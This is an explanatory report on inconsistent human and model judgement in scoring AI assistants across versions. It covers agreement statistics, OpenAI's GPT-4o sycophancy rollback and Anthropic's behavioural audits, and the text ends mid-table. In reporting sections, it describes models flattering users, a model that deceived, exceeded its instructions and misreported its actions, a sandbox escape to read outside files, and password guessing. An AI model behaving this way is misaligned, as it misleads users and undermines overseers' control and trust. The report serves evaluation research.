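# Inconsistent human judgement in scoring AI assistants across model versions

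## How an assistant's behaviour gets a score, and where the rater enters it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that a developer has trained to answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Developers keep training these systems after launch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company issued five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it came out in May 2024. A model version is one trained state of an assistant that a developer considers for release or compares with an earlier one. Before each release, the developer wants to know whether the new version behaves better than the old one.

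Software can assess some of an assistant's behaviour, for example by running the code it writes or checking a sum. Whether an answer is honest, tactful or useful to the person who asked is a matter of judgement, so developers use raters, people who score or compare an assistant's answers. A rater may be a contractor, an employee or an outside expert. A review panel is a group of raters whose judgements the developer combines into one verdict. A review round is one period of scoring with a given panel, set of instructions and set of answers. When raters disagree with one another, or with their own judgements from a month earlier, the score can change even though the assistant has not.

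### Three ways to score an answer

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they are about to leave their job and put their savings into a café, and asks for its opinion. The street already has three cafés, and the user expects to make a profit from the second month. One model version replies warmly that the idea is charming and that the user's enthusiasm will make it succeed. Another replies that the café is very unlikely to make a profit that soon, asks about the rent, and suggests a weekend stall as a cheap trial.

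A rater can give each answer an absolute rating, a number on a fixed scale. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked raters for a score from 1 to 7 based on accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and their own judgement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a large collection of people's reactions to language models, participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100 without showing the number. Absolute ratings can show that two answers are equally bad, but each rater has to decide what a 5 means. PRISM's participants used the slider differently enough from one another that the researchers also computed normalised scores, which express each rating relative to that person's average and spread.

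The second format is the preference pair, in which the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Raters don't have to interpret a scale, and they find comparison easier when the request is complicated. But their choice doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is, or how good either one is. If both versions had encouraged the café owner to borrow against their house, the rater would still have chosen one of them as better.

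With a rubric, the rater scores the answer against written criteria. For the café, these might be whether the answer identifies the weakest assumption in the plan, avoids praise that the plan does not support, and offers a next step. The rater marks each criterion and a formula combines the marks. In *Too Late to Prune*, a 2026 experiment on AI help in product design, raters scored teams' product proposals, and originality made up 70 per cent of the total, with 15 per cent each for usefulness and for how fully the team had worked the idea out. Whoever writes the rubric makes part of the judgement. In the café case, their choice of weights would determine whether a kind tone can make up for a missing warning.

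These formats can produce different results for the same answers. Bansal and colleagues turned people's ratings into preferences (a 5 beats a 4) and checked them against direct comparisons of the same pairs. Across 500 pairs, the two disagreed 58 per cent of the time. Ties account for some of this, because equal ratings counted as a disagreement whenever the direct comparison had a winner. Raters also seem to have used different criteria in each format, tending to give denser answers higher ratings but to favour accuracy when they saw two answers side by side. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, so the percentage is historical, but the reason for caution about mixing formats does not depend on the exact figure.

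### The same judgements in training and in release

Raters' judgements shape a version before anyone reviews it, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people are predicted to prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. It then collects human preferences and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a new answer. When the preferences are choices between pairs of answers, the Bradley-Terry formula is usually used to relate predicted scores to those choices. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If most raters liked the warm reply to the café owner, the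 reward model will predict high scores for warm replies to other hopeful founders, and the next version will produce more of them.

RLHF is now one of several training stages, and AI models supply much of the feedback that people used to give. But Lambert reports that the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Developers use the same kinds of judgement in training a version and in deciding whether to release it. According to OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o updates, one update used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal. The company also looks at such clicks, along with side-by-side preferences, when it tries a candidate version on a small share of users. A quirk in how people judge can therefore enter a version through training and then help that version pass review.

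Bansal and colleagues found a small-scale case of this, in which the reward model that looked better was the one trained on the format people used to judge the answers. They trained one model on ratings and one on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had each pick the best of several Alpaca answers. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained model's picks led plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model's by 5.3. When people rated answers, the leads were 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model.

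### The parts of a single score

It helps to write one rater's score for one answer as a sum:

score = Q + A + S + P + D + R

- Q is the quality of the version, the average score its answers would earn from all suitable raters under fixed conditions. This is the part the developer wants to know.
- A is the variation of the particular answer. A model writes a different reply each time, and some prompts are harder than others.
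- S is the rater's severity, a steady tendency to give lower or higher scores than others for the same answers.
- P is the rater's reaction to this answer, over and above severity. Someone who once lost money in a restaurant may mark the warm reply far down and be lenient about everything else.
- D is the day's variation: the rater is tired, or hurried, or has just read something much worse.
- R is the shift of the review round, which moves everyone's scores together, for instance because the instructions have changed.

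This is a simplification, since real effects may not simply add up, but sums of this kind are standard in the study of measurement. *How Far Are We?* (2026), which compares language models with human experts in mathematical modelling, uses a shorter sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a remainder. P and D both fall into that remainder, and they can be separated only if the same rater scores the same answer more than once. This is hard to do with people. A developer can ask a model for a fresh answer as often as it likes, but a person cannot completely forget what they thought the first time, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

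S, P and D belong to the rater, and they correspond to three terms from the psychology of judgement. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), use that word for unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be identical. Level noise is the spread in severity (S). Pattern noise is the spread in how raters respond to particular cases (P), and occasion noise comes from passing circumstances such as fatigue (D). The book counts occasion noise as a subset of pattern noise, so that, in the summary that Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give for cancer doctors,

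system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

where system noise is the total. R has no place of its own in the scheme. Within a single round it acts like what the book calls bias, an error that everyone shares.

Staff appraisal may be the nearest human parallel to scoring an assistant's conduct, and Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of an appraisal rating relates to the employee's performance. The rest is noise of the three kinds. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had many people label the same test questions and found that noise in the labels could move ChatGPT's measured performance by more than 4 per cent. Those questions concerned everyday plausibility, such as whether "He drinks milk" makes sense, which leaves much less room for disagreement than opinions on a café plan.

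Some of this variation may not be noise. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the concept applies mainly where an organisation wants its people to reach the same decisions, and that nobody should want identical film reviewers. Rating an assistant falls between these cases. Raters should agree on whether the café's forecast is realistic, but how gently the assistant should break the news is partly a matter of taste, and a developer who averages those differences away may lose useful information about its users. When the developer is only comparing two versions, though, both kinds of disagreement can mislead in the same way.

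### Which parts cancel in a comparison

Let every rater score both versions on the same prompts in the same review round. For any one rater and prompt, the difference between the two scores is

(Q₁ − Q₂) + (A₁ − A₂) + (P₁ − P₂) + (D₁ − D₂)

The rater's severity cancels in the difference between the two scores, because a strict rater takes the same amount off both answers. The shift of the round cancels too. The day's variation cancels only in part, because a bad mood that lasts the whole session affects both scores, while a lapse of attention on one answer affects only that answer's score.

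Scores can still vary widely after rater severity is accounted for. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reuses the PRISM ratings, in which each person scored answers from up to four models to the same prompt. The median gap between a person's highest and lowest score was 52 points on a 100-point scale. Severity cannot explain this gap, because the same person gave all the scores. The gap combines real differences between the models, chance variation in the answers they happened to give, and the person's own reactions to those answers.

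Collecting more answers will shrink A, as Wang's figures for HumanEval, a computer-marked test of 164 programming problems, illustrate. An analysis that treats two models' results as unrelated can rule out chance only if their scores differ by at least about 11 percentage points. Matching the results question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used AI judges instead of people and found that scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between repeated answers to a prompt as between repeated judgements of one answer. It recommends spending money on new answers before repeat judgements, though human raters may be less consistent than those AI judges.

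P is harder to remove. It would also average out if a rater's reactions varied at random from answer to answer. But suppose the new version is blunter than the old one in every reply, and a rater dislikes bluntness. That reaction then counts against the new version on answer after answer, and scoring a thousand more answers will not remove it. Only raters with other tastes can dilute it, so it remains if the whole panel shares the dislike.

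If different people score the two versions, their difference in severity remains in the difference between the scores. The product-design experiment shows how large this error could be. Its four raters gave average scores of 3.05, 4.19, 5.10 and 5.36 to essentially the same proposals, and the estimated severities of the strictest and the most lenient were 2.3 points apart. The researchers were trying to detect the benefit of having AI help early rather than late, which was 0.36 points. Because every rater scored every team's work, the differences in severity cancelled out. If the strictest rater had scored one group of teams and the most lenient the other, the difference in severity would have been more than six times as large as the effect. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds by simulation that using separate sets of raters for separate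 batches adds variation peculiar to each batch, and that establishing that a difference is real then takes a bigger budget. When a developer compares this month's average with last month's, R also remains in the difference.

In a preference pair, one person judges both answers at the same moment, so errors that affect both answers equally cancel out. This is a strong reason to use pairs when deciding which of two versions is better. Pairs don't help when checking a version against a fixed standard, such as a rule that at most one answer in a hundred may flatter the user. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, separates errors that shift all scores up or down from errors that change the order of the answers. Only the second kind harms a ranking, but both can distort a comparison with a fixed standard.

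### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of how far raters differ is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It can be badly misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two raters read the same 100 answers to people with weak business plans and mark those that break a rule against unearned praise. Each marks 10 answers, but they have only 2 in common. Their agreement rate is still 84%, because neither marked 82 of the answers.

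| | Second rater: violation | Second rater: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: violation | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| First rater: no violation | 8 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 2 + 82 = 84 answers, which sounds respectable. But two people who each marked 10 answers at random would, on average, both mark 1 (0.1 × 0.1 × 100) and both pass 81 (0.9 × 0.9 × 100), and so agree on 82. Kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced, subtracts this chance agreement:

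κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. In the example, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each rater had marked 50 answers and they had still agreed on 84, pₑ would have been 0.50 and kappa would have been 0.68.

So when bad behaviour is rare, the agreement rate mostly counts answers in which neither rater saw anything wrong. A second rater who passed all 100 answers without reading them would agree with the first on 90, and would look more reliable than the second rater who did read them. Kappa for that pair is 0. The agreement rate also tends to rise as violations become rarer, so raters can look more consistent on a better-behaved version even if they are no better at spotting violations. The violation rate doesn't reveal the disagreement,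 because both raters in the example would report 10 per cent. A panel that counted an answer as a violation when either rater marked it would report 18 per cent, and one that required both would report 2 per cent.

A high kappa does not show that the raters are right. If both enjoy warm replies, they will both pass flattery. Kishore built a shared bias toward longer answers into simulated scores from AI judges, and none of the standard checks of consistency and agreement detected it.

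Kappa in this form handles two raters and one set of categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, numerical scales and missing data. The intraclass correlation estimates what share of the variation in numerical scores comes from real differences between the items. Alpha and the intraclass correlation can differ widely on the same data. For the four raters in the product-design experiment, alpha was 0.03 for whole teams, while the intraclass correlation was 0.18 for a single rater and 0.46 for the average of all four. Alpha was near zero largely because it counts differences in how harshly raters score as disagreement. The raters' orderings of the teams were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.55, and all four scored the teams with early AI help above those with late help.

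## How developers score behaviour before releasing a new version

OpenAI published one of the fullest public accounts of a release review because the review had failed. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault developers call sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days, and on 2 May it described its checks and the results of each.

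### OpenAI's checks in May 2025

OpenAI described four kinds of check on a candidate version. One kind, offline evaluations, runs the version on prepared sets of prompts, with no users involved. These evaluations cover mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the company uses the results to estimate how useful the version will be to people.

In hands-on testing, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers spend a lot of time talking to the new version. They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, but they also rely on taste and on how the version feels to use. They are raters in the sense used here, though OpenAI mentions no scale or rubric.

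OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch. In May 2025 they dealt mainly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, and with answers in high-stakes situations such as conversations about suicide. OpenAI also tested its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as help with bioweapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour. It was starting to measure hallucination (presenting invented things as fact) and deception more widely, but used those results mostly to track progress and seldom to stop a release.

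Finally, the company runs an A/B test, the trial mentioned earlier on a small share of users, in which it also looks at patterns of use.

Human judgement of everyday behaviour came from expert testers, who knew the standard and could continue a conversation for as long as they liked, and from users, who had no standard to apply. A user's thumbs-up records only that they liked an answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

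OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to training separately and then merges them into one version. For this update, the adjustments included better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The update also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

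The resulting version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. This could matter a great deal to a user like the café owner in the earlier example.

Before OpenAI launched the new version of GPT-4o, offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, had generally gone well, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, was not yet part of the process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

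OpenAI had to decide whether those remarks alone justified holding back the update when its evaluations and A/B test were positive. It launched the update, citing the users' reaction. The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

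A bigger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the problem was that users liked the version. Testing more users would have measured more precisely how much they liked it. Adding raters of the same kind does not average out a shared reaction (P) like this one. Clicks had also helped to train the version, so counting them afterwards partly tested whether that training had worked.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch.

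### How much weight the testers' unease deserves

The company concluded that it should have paid closer attention to its testers, and for this update that is plainly right. Whether testers' unease should stop other launches depends on how often they feel uneasy about versions that turn out to be fine, which can't be determined from a single case.

Suppose a developer reviews 20 updates, 2 of which have a serious fault, and testers report that something feels off in both. If they also report this for 6 of the 18 sound updates, a rule that blocks every update testers feel uneasy about will stop 8 updates, and 6 of those will be false alarms. If they report it for only 1 sound update, the rule will stop 3 updates, with 1 false alarm. The April case fits both sets of numbers equally well.

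The public record is also a biased sample. OpenAI wrote about its testers' unease because the launch went badly. When testers have doubts about a version that then does well, no one has much reason to report it. OpenAI did not say how many of GPT-4o's five major updates had made testers uneasy. And if a developer blocks a launch, no one can learn from the version's use whether the doubts about it were justified.

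It is unclear how good a catch this was. The testers noticed the tone, and some felt that something was slightly wrong, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. Their remark was vague enough to fit many later failures, and they would have seemed just as perceptive if the update had turned out to be curt and dismissive.

The promise may still be a good one. Delaying an update usually takes a developer some time, whereas a harmful update reaches everybody who uses the assistant, so several false alarms for each real fault could be acceptable. Testers' unease can also lead a developer to measure a problem instead of blocking the release. If the testers' remarks had led someone to count how often the new version praised weak plans, OpenAI would have had a number relevant to the actual fault. A developer can also learn its own false-alarm rate with little effort by having each tester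 record before every launch whether the version should go out, and why.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). The model's main selling point was that it would work with less human assistance, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described the expected improvement over GPT-6 Astra as major.

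Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within a task's authorised scope and one of reporting its actions.

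Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had used its measurements of deception mostly to track progress. The Astra decision therefore fits the promise to let behaviour block a launch. The harder part of that promise is to block a launch when evaluation results look good and only the testers are worried. The decision is weaker evidence about that part, because the reported reasons for it include worse evaluation results.

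The public statements also mix a comparison between versions (worse than its predecessor) with a comparison against a fixed standard (short of the bar). Shared scoring errors cancel out in the comparison between versions if both took the same tests under the same conditions, but they remain in the comparison against the standard. There appears to be no public information on the size of the decline, the pass mark, or whether people or judge models did the scoring.

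Some of these judgements now come before any employee has used the new version. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published the same month, OpenAI lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among its security measures. A version that fails this evaluation would not reach the staff whose impressions OpenAI had promised to take more seriously.

### Anthropic's automated behavioural audit

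With each major release, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes a system card, a long document that reports the tests it ran. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September. Both names refer to the same trained model. Fable 5.1 is generally available and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users.

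The broadest test of behaviour in the card is an automated audit, in which AI models do most of the work of human testers and raters. Each session starts from one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. An investigator model acts out the scenario with the model under test. The investigator writes the system prompt, plays the user, and either makes up tool results or connects the tested model to real tools on an isolated computer. It can rewind and try a different approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions.

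Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions for each model in the comparison. The investigators were Mythos 5, an earlier Claude model, and a variant of it without safeguards. Mythos 5 also judged the sessions. Some scoring dimensions concern serious misuse, such as help with fraud or weapons. Others are closer to what a human rater might notice in the café conversation, including sycophancy, warmth, condescension and a "wet blanket" tone that discourages the user too much. The warm reply to the café owner could score well on warmth and badly on sycophancy.

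With few exceptions, the judge scores every transcript on every dimension, even irrelevant ones. A conversation about personal finance, for example, also gets scores for harmful sexual content and political propaganda. The average on a dimension therefore depends heavily on how many scenarios give the model a chance to misbehave in that way, so Anthropic describes the scores as "valuable primarily for comparing models". Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

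Developers can easily slip from comparing models to making an absolute claim. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". The audit supports the comparison with Opus 4.8 much better than the claim that the level was low.

Anthropic lists seven limitations of the audit. Most sessions are in English, for example, and few cover very long tasks or several AI models working together. Simulated scenarios may also unfold differently from real ones. Running many sessions does not fix these problems, and even 4,100 can miss rare behaviour. Something a model does once in every 5,000 comparable sessions has about a 44 per cent chance of never appearing in 4,100. An outside partner testing Fable 5.1 found that in one of thousands of trials the model had exploited a flaw to read files outside its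 sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but acknowledged that external evaluators had caught this and other recent cases that its internal evaluations had not.

### Why scores from different system cards do not form a series

Four cards from 2026 report an audit of this kind, but the audit changed each time, so differences in sycophancy scores between cards may partly reflect changes in the audit. The figures below for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of that model's card. The others come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the September card.

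| System card | Date | Scenarios (about) | Sessions per model (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 1,150 | 2,300 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 2,100 | 4,100 |

Anthropic said the May audit used the same version of the evaluation as the one for Mythos Preview, although the list of scenarios had grown. The new scenarios included 23 that begin from real work sessions offering a good opportunity to subvert Anthropic or its safety work. By July there were 163 scenarios of this kind.

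A change in the mix of test scenarios can change a model's average score even when its behaviour stays the same. Suppose that 200 of 1,300 scenarios give a model a chance to flatter someone, and that it averages 4 out of 10 for sycophancy in those and 1 in the rest. Its overall average is 1.46. If the developer adds 800 scenarios about computer security, where the model also averages 1, the overall average falls to 1.29.

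The judge may have changed too. Mythos 5 judged both the July and September audits. For May, Anthropic describes a separate judge model without naming it, but according to the chart captions, both investigator models, Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7, scored the sessions. A new judge can be stricter or more lenient than the old one, which has the same effect as the shift of a review round (R) among human raters.

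Some definitions also changed. In May, sycophancy meant unprompted "excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". In July and September, it meant unprompted "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", so a model that apologises too much now counts as sycophantic. This could affect scores, because staff who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that it apologised unprompted for earlier replies.

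These problems largely disappear in comparisons within a single card. Anthropic reports the older models on the same number of sessions and the same dimensions as the new one, so a harder list of scenarios or a stricter judge affects all of them. Opus 5 did largely better than Mythos 5 in the July audit and was still ahead on overall misaligned behaviour in September, when the list had about 500 more scenarios. This is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on the particular list of scenarios. It does not rule out a preference on the judge's part, because Mythos 5 was the judge both times and was also one of the two models compared.

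The scores in the cards could be linked if each new judge also scored a fixed set of old transcripts, which is known as the anchor response method. Anthropic's published descriptions of the audit don't mention this step.

### Where people still take part

People no longer read most of the material that the audit scores, but they strongly influence what it looks for. They write most of the scenario descriptions by hand, and each dimension needs a definition. Experts also read some of the transcripts. For the September card, they read hundreds out of the tens of thousands that the assessment generated.

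Human readers can notice a fault that nobody had thought to score. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, manual reviewers found that some computer-use exercises were rewarding destructive actions. A few showed the model a login screen without giving it the password, which encouraged it to guess common ones. Anthropic then built an evaluation for this behaviour and found that all its production models tried to guess the login details in every run. In the GPT-4o case, nobody turned a person's observation into a measurement in this way before the launch.

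Anthropic also collects impressions from people who try a version before release. Internal users of Opus 5 complained of overconfident claims followed by theatrical retractions, and of a condescending tone, especially in earlier snapshots. The audit, which newly scored condescension, found slightly more of it in Opus 5 than in the other models. On condescension, the impressions and scores agreed, but Anthropic noted that some other feedback did not match its attempts to measure the same things.

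The cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each had a part on informal reports of this kind. The September card's section on pilot use covers automated monitoring and the sandbox incident but has no separate part for users' impressions. Anthropic may well have gathered these impressions anyway, but readers of the card cannot compare them with the scores.

Many more people give feedback that is used in training. According to its system cards, Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make models misbehave. The cards do not give the number of workers, but a figure emerged in August 2026 from a disclosure about safety filters. In a Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not been running on its human feedback platforms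 between May 2025 and April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters and generated about 133 million exchanges.

That is about 2,660 exchanges per person over eleven months. The figure of 50,000 people counts everyone who had access during the period, not the number scoring answers at any one time. Some of the traffic came from attempts to provoke bad behaviour and from Anthropic's own teams. The great majority of people could hold open-ended conversations with the model as well as rate a fixed set of answers. The disclosure does not include the number who compared candidate versions shortly before a release.

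Outside vendors vetted these workers, and tens of thousands of people cannot share a standard the way a handful of model designers might, so it is more important that the same raters score both versions.

Neither company's account shows how consistent its raters are. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o review does not include the number of expert testers, the share who felt uneasy or any rule for settling disagreements among them. Anthropic's descriptions of its audit include no agreement rate or kappa, either between the judge model and the experts who read transcripts or between two experts reading the same transcript.

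The closest thing to such a figure is in the Opus 4.8 card, where Anthropic reports that its two investigator models generally agreed, and that switching between them never turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. This is a lenient test, because a clear advantage could have shrunk to no detectable difference and still passed, and both investigators were Claude models. An outsider who wants to know how often two people would agree about the reply to the café owner has to look at published research data.

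## How far raters disagree with one another in preference data

In published preference data, two people comparing the same pair of answers usually pick the same one 60 to 77 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would produce 50 per cent agreement. Most of these figures come from ordinary requests for help, so the disagreement is not limited to moral dilemmas.

### Agreement figures from RLHF projects, 2020 to 2023

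In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They paid freelance raters to choose the better of two summaries, gave them detailed instructions and sent them regular feedback. Raters agreed with one another on 72 per cent of comparisons in the training data. On the subset that the researchers had labelled most heavily, raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, at 77 and 73 per cent respectively.

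Researchers comparing pairs of summaries agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80 per cent when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Agreement rose to about 95 per cent when they discussed the comparisons with each other.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to many kinds of request and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. They agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group from the same vendors, who were not screened and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The gap is larger than the margins of error, so the screening did not make raters more consistent.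 It was meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers.

Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It picked crowd workers for the quality of their conversations with the model and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping variety would make up for lighter checking. On about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63 per cent of the time. They suspected this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

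In the evaluation of finished models in Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) report, three raters judged each comparison, using about 4,000 prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected measure for ordered scales, depending on the models compared. It was near the bottom of that range for closely matched models, such as the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, and near the top when one model was clearly better.

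A new model version is often close to the last one, so raters may agree least in the comparisons that matter most for a release. Bai and colleagues found a related pattern in their reward model, which predicted raters' choices with 74 per cent accuracy for answers from their earliest models but only 67 per cent for answers from their latest.

### More recent datasets

Public datasets often merge several people's ratings into one label, which hides the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings behind two such datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between two scores as a preference. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises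 large disagreements more than small ones, and found 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so agreement calculated from that release would have been higher.

Careful recruitment does not remove disagreement between raters. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers gave 50 people with degrees and near-perfect approval ratings a qualifying test of easy comparisons, then hired 16 of them. Their agreement averaged 67.0 per cent, ranging from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent across 11 types of task.

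Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared raters with verified labels instead of with one another. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced those labels under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and AI models to check code. When people labelled the same pairs without AI tools, they matched the verified label on 81 per cent of objective pairs and 76 per cent of subjective ones. These figures look high partly because the annotators discarded pairs they could not decide on.

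| Source | Who was compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with raters | Agreement rate | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | Agreement rate | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with one another | Agreement rate | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with one another | Agreement rate | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowd workers | Agreement rate | about 63% |
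| *Llama 2* | Three raters per comparison | Gwet's AC2 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| *HREF* | Four raters per pair | Leave-one-out agreement rate | 67.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref raters | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 raters | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| Liu and colleagues | Unaided people with verified labels | Agreement rate | 81% objective, 76% subjective |

### Why the figures are not interchangeable

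An agreement rate of 73 per cent and a kappa of 0.46 can describe the same data. If raters must choose one of two answers, and each position wins half the time, they would agree by chance on 50 per cent of pairs. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. Anthropic's agreement rate of 63 per cent would give a kappa of 0.26. This conversion does not work if raters can also declare a tie or express a slight preference.

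Gwet's measures differ from kappa in how they estimate chance agreement. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of medical answers, uses the simpler version, AC1, because kappa can be very low when one category is rare, even if raters nearly always agree. With two categories, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters place in one category.

The effect can be large. For the two raters in the earlier example, who each marked 10 of 100 answers and agreed on 84, kappa was only 0.11. With π at 0.1, chance agreement under AC1 is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.80. Yet the raters agreed on only 2 of the 18 answers that either had marked, so 0.80 would mislead a developer looking for rare bad behaviour.

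### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues called a pair "diverging" if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

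The share of pairs on which raters disagree depends partly on how many people judge each pair. If every rater independently departs from the prevailing view on 15 per cent of pairs, three raters will split on 38 per cent of pairs and four raters on 48 per cent, even though the raters are equally consistent in both cases.

To find the causes, the researchers read contested pairs and sorted them into ten categories within four classes.

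| Class | Category | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
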